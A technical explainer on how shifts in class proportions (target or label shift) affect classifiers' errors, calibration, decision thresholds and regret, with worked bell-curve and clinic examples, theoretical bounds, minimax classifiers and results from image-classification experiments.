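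The costs and the class proportions affect the best cut-off only through this product, which is also the threshold in Alsulaimawi's method. A change in the proportions therefore moves the best cut-off as far as a change in the costs by the same factor. A classifier trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives but used where 5% are positive makes the decisions that would be best if a miss were 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

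*Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) combines class proportion and cost into a single number called skew, which is their normalised product. If a disease affects 5% of patients and a miss is 19 times as costly as a false alarm, the skew is 50%, the same as when a disease affects half of patients and both errors are equally costly. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) describes how skew can be used to study a classifier's losses when the proportions, the costs or both change.

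An unchanged classifier can therefore be the right one by coincidence. For example, the classifier trained on the balanced dataset is right for a screening programme that considers a miss 19 times as bad as a false alarm. The comparisons below assume that both mistakes are equally bad.

Elkan also gave the rule for using the equivalence deliberately. To make a learning method with decision threshold p₀ behave as if its threshold were p\*, one multiplies the number of negative training examples by [p\*/(1 − p\*)] × [(1 − p₀)/p₀]. A bank that wants to block any payment with more than a 5% chance of fraud, using a method with a threshold of 50%, would keep one in 19 of the genuine payments in its training data. But Elkan advised against rebalancing for standard Bayesian and decision tree methods, because he found that it has little effect on the classifiers they produce. He recommended training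 on the data as they are, then using the classifier's probabilities to work out the best decision.

The equivalence between a more common disease and a more harmful missed case holds only for decisions. If missing a case becomes more harmful, the probabilities are still correct and the clinic only has to move its threshold. If the disease becomes more common, the probabilities are wrong too, which matters to a doctor who weighs them against the risks of a treatment.

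### Two bell curves

A small example shows how much the unchanged threshold can cost. There is one numerical input. In the negative class it follows a bell curve centred on −1, and in the positive class one centred on +1, both with a variance of 1. The likelihood ratio at x is then e²ˣ, and the cut-off with the fewest errors is

x = ½ ln(share of negatives / share of positives)

When the classes are equally common, the best cut-off is 0. Each class has 15.9% of its curve on the wrong side, so the error at this cut-off is 15.9% whatever the class proportions are. With 5% positives, the best cut-off is ½ ln 19, or 1.47. Only 0.7% of negatives lie above it, but 68% of positives lie below it. The overall error at this cut-off is 0.95 × 0.7% + 0.05 × 68%, or 4.0%.

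The table gives the errors of classifiers that have learned the posterior for their training data perfectly.

| Positives in training | Cut-off | Error at 5% positive | Error at 50% positive | Error at 95% positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.47 | 4.0% | 34% | 65% |
| 30% | 0.42 | 8.8% | 18% | 27% |
| 50% | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Best attainable | varies | 4.0% | 15.9% | 4.0% |

When the classifier trained on 5% positives is used on data that is half positive, its error rises from 4.0% to 34%. Part of this rise is unavoidable because the task is harder, and even the best classifier would misclassify 15.9% of the examples. The remaining 18 percentage points are regret, which is the classifier's error minus the lowest error attainable on the target. At 95% positive, the error is 65%, and nearly all of it is regret because the task is as easy as it was at 5%.

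The harm to the classifier trained at 50% is harder to notice. Its error stays at 15.9% when positives fall to 5%, so anyone who tracks its accuracy sees nothing wrong. But moving the cut-off from 0 to 1.47 would now reduce the error to a quarter of that.

A classifier's error rate can fall while its regret rises. A classifier trained on data with 30% positives has an error rate of 13.9% on similar data. When only 5% of cases are positive, its error rate falls to 8.8%, but this is more than twice the 4.0% attainable at that proportion.

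Moving the cut-off from 0 to 1.47 changes the answer only for inputs between those two numbers. Out of 1,000 examples at 5% positive, about 144 negatives and 26 positives fall in that range. The corrected classifier gets the 144 right and the 26 wrong, so it makes 118 fewer mistakes overall, but it misses 34 of the 50 positives instead of 8. The new cut-off is the best choice if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, but it would be a terrible choice if the positives were people with a treatable cancer.

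Davis simulated the same two curves with 10,000 points, for a drop in the positive class from 50% to 20%. The uncorrected classifier misclassified 15.9% of the points, and the corrected one 11.2%. The correction reduced errors on the common class from 1,269 to 362 but increased errors on the rare class from 319 to 756.

### Wrong probabilities, a misplaced threshold and outdated test scores

*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, Kalinowski et al., 2023) distinguishes the effects of target shift on a classifier's calibration, its decision rule and the test scores its developers reported. Each can go wrong independently, and fixing one does not always fix the others.

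In the bell-curve example, the classifier trained on 50% positives gives an input of x = 1 an 88% chance of being positive. When only 5% of inputs are positive, the true chance is 28%, and the classifier's average score is 25%, five times the real share of positives. Target shift also makes prediction sets less reliable. In *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated three overlapping classes whose proportions changed from 10%, 60% and 30% to 30%, 20% and 50%. They used the best possible source classifier and a single cut-off for all classes, set on source data. After the change, the sets contained the true class less often than intended. Reweighting the source data by class restored the intended coverage.

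Correct probabilities lead directly to a correct threshold, but a clinic can also correct its threshold and still record the wrong probabilities for its patients. Wrong probabilities don't always cause wrong decisions. If a patient's true chance of illness is 97% and the classifier's score is 80%, any threshold below 80% classifies the patient as ill in both cases.

Developers often tune a threshold on their own data to maximise a measure such as F1, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity. Godau and colleagues found that thresholds tuned this way did not carry over to data with other class proportions. They also looked at 53 papers published between January 2020 and early March 2023 that used any of their datasets. Only one explicitly mentioned recalibration, and about three quarters reported no decision rule, which probably means the predicted class was simply the one with the highest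 score.

Test scores can mislead even after correcting the classifier. With a cut-off of 1.47, the bell-curve classifier has an error of 34% on a balanced test set and 4.0% when 5% of cases are positive. Both figures are correct, but only the second is informative about how the classifier performs in use. Flores and colleagues note that comparing accuracies on samples with different prevalences is generally not meaningful.

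Because the error rate within each class stays the same, the shift does not affect some performance measures. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) describes a measure computed from the confusion matrix as independent of the class proportions if it depends only on sensitivity and specificity, and extends the idea to measures of ranking and of probabilities.

| Unaffected by the class proportions | Affected by the class proportions |
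|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity | Precision |
| Balanced accuracy | Accuracy |
| ROC curve and the area under it (AUC) | F1 and Matthews correlation coefficient |
| Mean squared error of the scores within each class | Brier score |

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures the correlation between predicted and true classes, and the Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the share of negatives flagged as positive, at every threshold. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative. For the two bell curves, this area is 0.92 at any class proportion.

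*Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) holds sensitivity at 0.80 and specificity at 0.90 while the share of positives falls from 50% to 0.1%. Accuracy rises from 0.85 to 0.90 because the classifier is better at recognising negatives and there are more of them. F1 falls, however. The standard formula gives 0.84 at 50% positives and 0.14 at 1%, mostly because precision drops sharply. Someone who checked only one of these metrics would conclude that the classifier had either improved or stopped working, depending on the metric.

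Because target shift does not affect these measures, they can't reveal a misplaced threshold to someone monitoring a classifier. Flores and colleagues criticise the AUC because it describes how well an ideally calibrated version of the scores would perform, rather than how well the actual scores do. Correcting for target shift adds the same constant to every patient's log-odds. This doesn't change the ranking of patients, so the ROC curve stays the same and the correction selects a different point on it. In the example, sensitivity goes from 84% to 32% and specificity from 84% to 99.3%.

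Godau and colleagues recommend expected cost for predicting performance on the target. It is the sum of the class error rates from the old test set, each multiplied by the cost of that mistake and by the new class proportion. With equal costs, this is the expected overall error. The calculation doesn't need new labels, but it requires knowing or estimating the new class proportions.

### When the harm is small and when it is large

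The correction changes a decision only if the old and corrected scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold. When positives fall from 50% to 5%, this happens for inputs with old scores between 50% and 95%. If few inputs have such scores, leaving the classifier unchanged does little harm.

Target shift barely affects a classifier that separates its classes almost perfectly. With the bell curves moved further apart, to −3 and +3, the classifier trained at 50% positive misclassifies 0.13% of examples. At 5% positive, a better cut-off would reduce that to 0.05%, a gain of less than one example in a thousand. Even the classifier trained at 5% positive and used at 95% misclassifies only 0.6%, compared with 65% when the curves were at −1 and +1.

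At the other extreme, suppose the two curves coincide, so the input contains no information about the class. A classifier trained at 5% positive gives everything a score of 5% and always answers "negative". If the proportion of positives rises to 95%, it is wrong 95% of the time, whereas always answering "positive" would be wrong 5% of the time. The harm is greatest when the classes overlap heavily and the training data are skewed, because the classifier then relies mostly on the class proportions, which have changed. Balanced training data limit the damage. With the partly overlapping symmetrical curves above, the error of the classifier trained at 50% positive never rises above 15.9%.

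When one class is rare in the target, even the best classifier may barely beat always predicting the common one. With the curves at −1 and +1 and 5% positives, the lowest attainable error is 4.0%, while the trivial answer, always "negative", gives 5%. At 1% positives, the lowest attainable error is 0.95%, against 1% for the trivial answer, and the best classifier finds fewer than one in ten of the positives. Drummond and Holte, in *Severe Class Imbalance*, argue that a classifier has to beat the trivial answer appreciably to be useful, and that noise in the data can make this impossible for any algorithm. Low regret on such a target is therefore little evidence that the classifier is worth using.

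Skewed training data can also harm a classifier in ways that correcting the odds cannot fix. Elkan describes how C4.5, a method for growing decision trees, often prunes the tree to a single node when all classes but one are rare. The pruned tree gives every input the same score and assigns it to the common class, so multiplying the odds by a constant cannot recover the distinctions that pruning removed.

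For this reason among others, developers who look for rare things often train on balanced data and correct the probabilities afterwards. *Finding rare objects and building pure samples* (2008) does this for quasars, very bright and distant galactic nuclei that are rare among the objects a telescope records. Training on roughly equal numbers helps the algorithm find the class boundaries. According to the paper, however, the corrected probabilities generally differ from those that retraining on the new proportions would produce. The two would agree if the model had learned the exact posterior in both cases, but a real model has limited data and flexibility, and the mix of examples affects which regions it fits well.

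### Neural networks

The derivation assumed correct source probabilities, which neural networks often fail to provide. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* says their scores are often overconfident, and Godau and colleagues note that deep networks tend to be poorly calibrated straight after training.

However, an unchanged network's error depends only on its error rate for each class and the new class proportions. Whether a better threshold exists depends on the ROC curve and the new proportions. Neither depends on calibration, so both harms in the bell-curve example can occur however poorly calibrated the network is.

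Networks can also be expected to learn the class proportions of their training data. Alsulaimawi reviews a classical result that the output minimising common training losses, including squared error and cross-entropy, is the posterior of the training distribution, regardless of the network's architecture. A network that fits its data well will therefore favour the classes that were common in training, though how closely it approaches this posterior depends on its capacity and its data.

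Calibration affects how wrong the probabilities become and how well the correction works. Suppose a network's log-odds differ from the true source log-odds by some amount at each input. Target shift adds a constant to this error, and the correction removes the constant but leaves the original error unchanged.

The two mistakes can cancel out. If a network trained on the balanced bell curves gave log-odds that were too low by 1 everywhere, its cut-off would be at 0.5, which is the best cut-off for a population with 27% positives. Now suppose instead that the network is overconfident, with log-odds twice what they should be. This doesn't affect its decisions on balanced data, because the cut-off is still 0. But at 5% positive, the standard correction moves the cut-off to 0.74, only half as far as necessary. This reduces the error from 15.9% to 5.9%, compared with 4.0% at the correct cut-off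 and 5% for always answering "negative".

Flores and colleagues explain why this kind of fault can go unnoticed. For a single set of costs and proportions, a classifier needs to be calibrated only around its decision threshold, but a shift in proportions moves that threshold. The clinic's doctors used to apply a threshold of 50%, but at 8% prevalence the threshold on the network's unadjusted scores becomes 1.1%. If the network's very low scores are unreliable, nobody will have had much reason to check them before the shift.

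Temperature scaling, the most popular way to recalibrate a network, divides all its log-odds by one number. This can correct overconfidence, but it cannot add the constant to the log-odds that target shift requires. *RCAF for patient-level thyroid ultrasound malignancy prediction under leakage-free evaluation and calibration* points out this limitation for a network whose development data were 73.9% benign and whose test data were 52.2% benign. Correcting for the class proportions reduced the calibration error on the test data. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) points out that adding a constant is not enough either, because the estimated probabilities are miscalibrated even without a shift.

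Godau and colleagues trained networks on 30 medical image tasks and tested them on data with class ratios from 1:1 to 10:1. The development data were balanced, and calibration error generally grew as the test data became less balanced. Temperature scaling did not prevent this. Fitting both a divisor and a constant for each class, on old data reweighted to the new proportions, kept calibration error close to zero. It also reduced the expected cost of the networks' decisions by 25% on average, compared with no recalibration.

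A test of a heart model gives unusually direct evidence that a real network's predictions can be wrong by a nearly constant amount. In *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026) tested a released network that uses an electrocardiogram to estimate the probability that a patient has each of 11 heart conditions, or any of them. In 45,878 patients at a Boston hospital, the prevalence of these conditions ranged from 0.6% to 22.4%, but the average predicted probabilities were all between 28% and 42%. For aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, the average prediction was 40%, but 5.1% of patients had it.

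The same overestimates appeared on the model's own benchmark data, so the move to a new hospital did not cause them. The scores looked as if each condition affected about half of all patients, which is what weighting the classes equally in training would produce. A model trained at 50% prevalence can be corrected by adding the log-odds of the real prevalence to the log-odds of each score. Otabor and colleagues did this with the prevalences from the training data. On the benchmark, the correction reduced the average gap between predicted and observed prevalence across the 12 outputs from 25 percentage points to 1.4.

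As the theory predicts, the correction did not change the network's overconfidence. For leakage of the pulmonary valve, the true log-odds in Boston rose by only 0.56 for each unit of the network's log-odds, both before and after the correction. The corrected probabilities were slightly better than giving every patient the average risk, whereas the original ones were far worse. Refitting the scale of the log-odds as well, using labels from the hospital, improved the probabilities a little further.

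## How large the damage can be in theory

### The change in error

A fixed classifier's overall error is the average of its class error rates, e(y), weighted by the class proportions, and target shift changes only the weights. Subtracting the source error from the target error gives

change in error = the sum of [q(y) − p(y)] × e(y) over all classes

This formula is exact for any fixed classifier. At the pneumonia clinic, the share of ill patients rises by 7.9 percentage points and the share of healthy patients falls by the same amount. The error rate therefore rises by 0.079 × 38% − 0.079 × 0.04%, or 3.0 percentage points.

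A bound follows in a few steps. Let d be the sum of all the increases in class proportions. It equals the sum of all the decreases, because both sets of proportions add up to one. Statisticians call d the total variation distance between p(y) and q(y). The classes that grow add at most d times the worst class error rate to the overall error. The classes that shrink take away at least d times the lowest class error rate. Swapping the growing and shrinking classes gives the same limit for a fall in error, so

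|change in error| ≤ d × (worst class error rate − lowest class error rate)

With two classes, the two sides are always equal. With more, they are equal only if all the growth is in classes with the highest error rate and all the shrinkage is in classes with the lowest. In the earlier example with three classes, bacterial pneumonia stayed at 10%, viral pneumonia rose from 10% to 40%, and "neither" fell from 80% to 50%, so d is 0.3. Suppose the error rates for these classes are 40%, 30% and 5%, in that order. The overall error then rises from 11% to 18.5%, an increase of 7.5 points, while the bound allows 10.5. The increase is smaller than the bound because viral pneumonia, the class that grew, does not have the highest error rate.

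If all classes have the same error rate, the overall error doesn't change, however far the proportions move. If the rates differ, the target error lies between the lowest and highest class error rates, even when the new proportions are unknown, because it is a weighted average of those rates. For the clinic, the range is 0.04% to 38%.

A developer who knows only the overall source error can use a cruder limit. Each class's contribution to the target error, q(y)e(y), equals its contribution to the source error times its importance weight. The target error is therefore at most the source error times the largest weight. At the clinic, this gives a limit of 80 × 0.076%, or 6.1%, about twice the actual error of 3.1%.

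### A looser bound that covers more cases

Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, prove a bound that also allows for changes within the classes. Their Theorem 3.1, written with the symbols used here, is

|change in error| ≤ 2d × (worst class error rate) + 2(k − 1) × Δ

Here k is the number of classes, and Δ is the largest change between source and target in the rate of any one kind of error, such as mistaking viral pneumonia for bacterial. Under exact target shift, these rates don't change, so Δ is zero and the second term vanishes.

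The paper calls the highest error rate of any class the "balanced error rate", a name that usually means the average of the class error rates. Replacing it with the average can break the inequality when there are more than two classes.

For exact target shift, the theorem gives a bound at least twice as large as the one above. In the three-class example, it allows a change of 24 points, while the simpler bound allows 10.5 and the actual change is 7.5. It also allows a nonzero change when all class error rates are equal, although the true change is then zero. This happens because the proof takes the absolute value of each class's change before adding them, so a fall in one class can't offset a rise in another.

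Tachet des Combes and colleagues wanted a bound to guide classifier training, and its looseness matters less for that purpose. Unlike earlier bounds of this type, Theorem 3.1 does not involve the best possible labelling rules in source and target, which nobody knows in practice. It suggests keeping the worst class error rate low, which requires only source labels, and learning features whose distribution within each class is the same in source and target.

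### Why regret grows

How much of the new error was avoidable depends on the lowest error attainable at each set of proportions.

With two classes, a fixed classifier's error is a straight line when plotted against the share of positives. Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, write it as

error = (FN − FP) × share of positives + FP

where FN is the share of positives that the classifier misses and FP is the share of negatives that it flags. They recommend plotting this line in full, because the proportions in a test set may not be those in use. One DNA dataset, for example, has as many positives as negatives, while the ratio in real DNA is nearer 1 to 20.

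Their plot for a Japanese dataset of credit applications compares a full decision tree with a "stump" that makes only one split. The lines cross at 44.5% positive, which is also the share of positives in the dataset, so the two would tie in a test on the data as they stand. The stump is better if the share of positives is higher, and the tree is better if it is lower.

The example in which a cough is the only input shows how the lines of several classifiers relate to each other. As before, 80% of ill patients and 5% of healthy patients cough. The only three sensible rules are to flag nobody, to flag the coughers, and to flag everybody.

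| Share of patients who are ill | Flag nobody | Flag coughers | Flag everybody | Lowest attainable error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 5.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 8% | 8.0% | 6.2% | 92% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 82.6% | 82.6% | 17.4% | 17.4% | 17.4% |
| 99% | 99% | 19.9% | 1% | 1% |

The last column rises and then falls. The lowest attainable error is always a concave function of the share of ill patients, meaning that its graph never dips below a straight line drawn between two of its points. This is because any classifier's error in a population halfway between two others is the average of its errors in those two, and each of those errors is at least the lowest attainable in its population. The lowest attainable error at the halfway point is therefore at least the average of the lowest attainable errors at the ends.

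This is a standard result in detection theory, the branch of engineering that deals with telling signals, such as radar echoes, from noise. *Hypothesis Testing*, a course handout (Schniter, 2002), lists it among the basic facts about decisions with unknown class proportions. *Minimax Regret Classifier for Imprecise Class Distributions* (Alaiz-Rodríguez, Guerrero-Curieses and Cid-Sueiro, 2007) cites a 1968 textbook by Harry Van Trees for the proof. (The paper calls the curve "convex", but the curve it plots is concave in the usual sense.) *Box-Constrained Optimization for Minimax Supervised Learning* (Gilet, Barbosa and Fillatre, 2021) extends the result to any number of classes when the inputs can take only finitely many values.

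The line for the best source classifier meets this curve at the training proportion, because no classifier does better there. It never passes below the curve anywhere else. The vertical gap between the two is the regret. Because the line is straight and the curve bends down away from it, the regret never shrinks as the target proportion moves further from the training proportion in either direction.

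How soon regret appears depends on the shape of the curve. A clinic that trained its classifier when 0.1% of patients were ill would flag nobody, and this remains the best rule until 5.9% are ill. Up to that point, the clinic's error grows but its regret is zero. After that, each extra percentage point of illness adds 0.85 points of regret, and above 82.6% it adds two points. Regret can't grow faster than this, because neither the line nor the curve can be steeper than one point of error per point of illness.

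The curve in this example is made of straight segments, as it is whenever the number of possible inputs is finite. With continuous inputs the curve is often smooth, and regret then grows roughly with the square of the shift. For the two bell curves at −1 and +1, a classifier trained at 50% positive has a regret of 0.5 points at 40% positive, 2.0 points at 30% and 4.7 points at 20%. Small shifts from a smooth part of the curve therefore cause little avoidable error, even if they change the error noticeably.

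### The minimax classifier

Someone who expects the class proportions to change, but can't predict the change, can choose a classifier for the worst case. A fixed classifier's overall error never exceeds its highest per-class error rate, so the minimax classifier is the one that minimizes that rate.

The classical way to find the classifier with the lowest worst-case error is to find the least favourable proportion, where the curve of lowest attainable error peaks, and use the best classifier for that proportion. If the peak is smooth, this classifier has the same error at every proportion. No other classifier can have a lower worst-case error, because at the least favourable proportion every classifier has an error at least as high as the peak.

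In the cough example, the peak is a corner at 82.6% ill, where flagging coughers and flagging everybody are equally good. Neither rule's error line is horizontal there. The solution is to mix the two rules at random by flagging every cougher and a random 13% of the other patients. The error is then 17.4% among both the ill and the healthy.

The minimax rule lowers the worst-case error rate only slightly, from 20% for flagging coughers to 17.4%, but it makes many more errors when the illness is rare. When 0.1% of patients are ill, it misclassifies 17.4% of all patients, compared with 5.0% for flagging coughers and 0.1% for flagging nobody.

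Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues construct a similar case where only a random mixture gives a constant error, though such corners were not common in their simulations. A later paper, *Softmin Discrete Minimax Classifier for Imbalanced Classes and Prior Probability Shifts*, proposes a randomised classifier that has nearly equal error rates across classes and can be added to an already trained neural network.

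Equal class error rates are not enough to make a classifier minimax. Tossing a coin gives an error of 50% in both classes, far above the lowest equal error rate a classifier can achieve. According to *Discrete Box-Constrained Minimax Classifier for Uncertain and Imbalanced Class Proportions*, a rule that equalises the class risks is minimax when it also maximises the lowest attainable risk.

Training on balanced data does not generally produce a minimax classifier either. It does for the two bell curves, because they are symmetrical and the curve of lowest attainable error peaks at 50%. In the cough example, a classifier trained on balanced data would flag coughers, and its error rates would differ between the classes.

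The minimax classifier guards against every possible proportion, including ones that will never occur. Gilet and colleagues therefore ask experts for a lower and an upper limit on each class proportion and minimise the worst error within those limits. If the clinic is sure that at most 10% of patients will be ill, the best protection is to flag patients who cough, which keeps the error to at most 6.5%.

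The idea was tested on data from the Framingham study, which followed 3,658 people for ten years, during which 15% developed coronary heart disease. Widening the limits around the training proportions brought the error rates of the two classes closer together and improved the detection of future heart disease, but it also raised the worst error possible within those limits.

### Minimising the largest regret

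A high error is less worrying if no classifier could have done much better, so one might prefer to minimise the largest regret, which is the gap between a classifier's error and the lowest possible error. For ordinary error rates, this gives the same classifier as minimising the largest error. As the class proportions change, a fixed classifier's error follows a straight line and the lowest possible error follows a concave curve, so the gap is largest at one of the ends, where everyone belongs to a single class. Always predicting that class would produce no mistakes there, so the regret at each end equals the classifier's error rate on that class.

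Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues show that the two goals can differ when correct decisions are worth more in one class than in another. In direct marketing, for instance, the worst case is that nobody buys, so the minimax response is to contact nobody. This avoids losses but could miss a large profit.

One test used an insurance dataset in which 6% of people were buyers. Picking a non-buyer cost 1 unit and picking a buyer earned 17. The minimax classifier could lose at most 0.02 units per person, but its regret could reach 16.3 out of a possible 17. The largest regret was 2.78 for the ordinary classifier and 0.92 for the classifier designed to minimise regret.

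On a dataset of handwritten digits where all mistakes count equally, both methods reduced the largest regret from 6.1% to 2.9%, as the theory predicts. Balancing the classes in training was less reliable. Compared with ordinary training, it lowered the largest regret on four of the eight datasets, left it unchanged on one and raised it on three.

Guarding against every possible class proportion can also do more harm than ignoring the shift. On Australian credit data, when one class made up at least 20% of the target and the other at least 25%, the ordinary classifier's regret was at most 0.03 units, while the classifier designed for every proportion had a regret of up to 0.64. A version designed for the restricted range did as well as the ordinary classifier.

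### When the proportions reverse

The largest losses occur when the inputs contain no information about the class, as with the two coinciding bell curves. Suppose 99% of the training data belong to class A and 1% to class B. The best classifier always predicts A and has an error of 1%. If the proportions reverse, its error rises to 99%, of which 98 points are regret.

This case reaches the limits given earlier. The total variation distance is 0.98 and the class error rates are 0% and 100%, so the first bound allows a change of at most 98 points. The importance weight of class B is 99, so the cruder limit gives 99 × 1% = 99%. Theorem 3.1 allows a change of 196 points, although an error rate cannot change by more than 100.

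No choice of classifier avoids the problem altogether. *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* proves that, under target shift between two classes, the larger of a classifier's source and target errors is at least

½ × |change in the share of positives| × (1 − |sensitivity − share of negatives flagged|)

If the inputs contain no information, a classifier flags positives and negatives equally often, so the last factor is 1 and the bound is 0.98/2, or 49%. This bound is nearly exact. No fixed classifier can do better in both populations than a coin toss, which has an error of 50% in each. A minimax classifier therefore has a 50% error everywhere, which avoids a possible 99%, but anyone who knew the current proportions could have an error of 1%.

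Even weak information in the inputs can limit the damage if the classifier uses it. A classifier with a source error of 0.1% instead of 1% would have an error of at most 99 × 0.1%, or 9.9%, after the same reversal. When one class makes up 99% of the source data, a source accuracy of 99% guarantees only that the error after the reversal is at most 99%.

### Unequal costs, small samples and changes within classes

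The error identity treats all mistakes as equally bad. If some are worse than others, the identity still holds when each class's error rate is replaced by its average loss per example. Suppose the clinic counts a false alarm as a loss of 1 and a missed case of pneumonia as a loss of 20. The average loss is then 7.6 per ill patient and 0.0004 per healthy patient, and the overall loss per patient rises from 0.008 to 0.61 during the outbreak. Equal class error rates no longer protect against a shift. A classifier that is wrong about 20% of each group has an average loss of 4 per ill patient and 0.2 per healthy patient, so its overall loss per patient rises with the proportion of ill patients. With more than two classes, the loss may also depend on which wrong answer the classifier gives, and class error rates don't measure this difference.

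All the formulas also assume that the class error rates are known, but developers have to estimate them from limited data. The clinic's sensitivity of 62% came from only 100 ill patients, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 52% to 72%. When 0.1% of patients are ill, a ten-point difference in sensitivity changes the overall error by only 0.01 points. When 8% are ill, it changes the error by 0.8 points, so the predicted January error could be anywhere from about 2.3% to 3.9%. A shift towards a rare class multiplies the effect of this uncertainty on the overall error by the class's importance weight, which is 80 here.

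Limited training data also affect the regret argument, which assumed the best possible classifier for the source. A real classifier's line usually lies somewhat above the curve even at the training proportion, so it has some regret before any shift occurs. That regret can shrink if the proportions move in the right direction, as with the earlier network whose log-odds were too low.

Finally, the class error rates may themselves change. If so, one has to add a second term to the identity:

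change in error = the sum of [q(y) − p(y)] × e(y) + the sum of q(y) × [change in e(y)]

Suppose the outbreak involves a milder pneumonia and the clinic's sensitivity falls from 62% to 50%. This adds 0.08 × 12, or about 1 percentage point, to the January error. A 1-point fall in specificity would add almost as much, because 92% of patients are healthy. A small change within a common class can therefore add as much error as a large change within a rare one.

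Researchers disagree about how often this second term is small enough to ignore. Lipton and colleagues consider target shift a reasonable assumption in many practical situations, but Tachet des Combes and colleagues write that it "clearly fails in most practical applications". Their example is a classifier that moves from computer-generated images to photographs. A minimax classifier offers no protection in such cases, because its error stays constant only if the error rate for each class does.

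## How much accuracy and calibration classifiers lose in experiments

Two real datasets seldom differ only in their class proportions, so most researchers who measure the damage from target shift create the shift themselves. They take a labelled dataset, choose new class proportions, and draw examples at random from each class to match those proportions.

In 2018, Lipton and colleagues described three ways of choosing class proportions, and later papers have reused them. A knock-out shift deletes part of one class from the training data. With ten equally common classes, deleting half of one lowers its share from 10% to 5.3%. A tweak-one shift gives one class a chosen share, say 90%, and divides the rest equally among the others. A Dirichlet shift draws all the proportions at random from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of shares that add up to one.

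The Dirichlet parameter α sets the severity of the shift. The classes are almost equally common when α is large, but one class often makes up more than half of the data when α is small. For ten classes, the total variation distance from equal shares averages 0.12 at α = 10, 0.35 at α = 1 and 0.71 at α = 0.1. The largest possible distance is 0.9, when every example belongs to the same class. *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* (Azizzadenesheli, Liu and colleagues, 2019) added a minority-class shift, which makes several classes rare at once.

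Random draws within each class keep the class-conditional distributions the same, apart from sampling noise, so any change in a fixed classifier's accuracy must come from the proportions. Real shifts rarely change only the proportions. Alsulaimawi, who also simulated shifts by resampling, warns that the inputs may change subtly when a classifier is deployed. Such changes are easy to mistake for target shift because, as Roschewitz and colleagues point out, a change in image characteristics can affect a model's outputs in much the same way as a change in prevalence. The experimenter also chooses the severity, so a simulation measures the effect of a shift of a given size but not how often such shifts occur.

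### Digits and small photographs

Lipton and colleagues experimented on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes such as dogs and trucks. Their classifier was a network with 256 hidden neurons, which was small for photographs even in 2018. On CIFAR-10 they varied the share of one class from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points and averaged the results over all ten choices of class. They plotted the accuracies as curves without listing the numbers, and concluded that correcting for the shift improved predictions.

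In theory, the accuracy curve for an uncorrected classifier trained on balanced data should be flat, apart from chance. A fixed classifier's error is the average of its class error rates, weighted by each class's share of the test data. Averaged over the ten choices of class, every share is still 10%, so the average error is the same whatever share the chosen class gets. This also holds for Dirichlet shift, where each class has an average share of 10% at every α. Experiments of this design can therefore show regret, as a gap between the uncorrected and corrected classifiers, but not a fall in the uncorrected classifier's average accuracy.

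Azizzadenesheli and colleagues found that accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose with the severity of the shift. They explained that the task becomes easier because, when the proportions are very uneven, always predicting the most common class is usually right. On average, though, only a classifier that uses the new proportions can benefit from this. They also measured F1 averaged over the classes, since mistakes on rare classes barely affect accuracy. At α = 0.01, the uncorrected classifier had high accuracy but a rather low F1.

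When they skewed the training data instead and tested on balanced data, every method's accuracy fell as the shift grew. But in this design the rare classes also have fewer training examples, so part of the fall may be because the network learned those classes poorly.

In *Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift* (2021), Wu, Guo and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and tested it on a stream of 100,000 images in which 55% showed dogs and each of the other nine classes made up 5%. The unchanged network misclassified 12.4% of the images. The best fixed reweighting of its outputs reduced this by more than a third, to 7.8%.

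In other streams, cats gradually replaced the extra dogs, or the two alternated at regular intervals. The unchanged network's error was 11.6% every time, as the theory predicts. The overall mix was the same, with 30% dogs and 30% cats, and the order of the images doesn't affect a fixed classifier's overall error. The best fixed reweighting only reduced the error to 10.2%.

The harm depends on which classes change as well as on the size of the change. The two mixes are about equally far from balanced, with total variation distances of 0.45 and 0.40, but the avoidable error was 4.7 points in the first and 1.4 in the second. This is probably because dogs and cats look alike. If dogs are eleven times as common as cats, "dog" is a good guess for an unclear image, but if both are equally common, the proportions don't help to decide between them.

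The network's error rate on dogs in general is uncertain by about a percentage point, because the CIFAR-10 test set contains only 1,000 pictures of dogs. Wu and colleagues report that the 12.4% varied by only 0.04 points between runs, but this understates the uncertainty because each dog picture appeared about 55 times in the stream.

### Regret and the severity of the shift

Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, measured how much accuracy networks regained after a correction based on estimated class proportions. The correction first recalibrates the network on source data, with a separate constant for each class, and then adjusts for the new proportions. The table gives the median gains in percentage points for the largest samples tested.

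| Dataset and correction | α = 10 (mild) | α = 1 | α = 0.1 (severe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, proportions only | 0.25 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| CIFAR-10, with recalibration | 0.8 | 2.1 | 5.8 |
| CIFAR-100, proportions only | 11.9 | 12.2 | 14.2 |
| CIFAR-100, with recalibration | 21.1 | 21.7 | 24.3 |

The results for CIFAR-10 fit the theory fairly well. If the curve of lowest attainable error is smooth, regret should grow roughly with the square of a small shift. As α falls from 10 to 0.1, the average distance from equal shares grows about sixfold, and the gain from correcting the proportions alone grows about twentyfold. With recalibration, the gain grows only sevenfold, probably because some of the gain at α = 10, where the shift is mild, comes from repairing faults that the network had before the shift.

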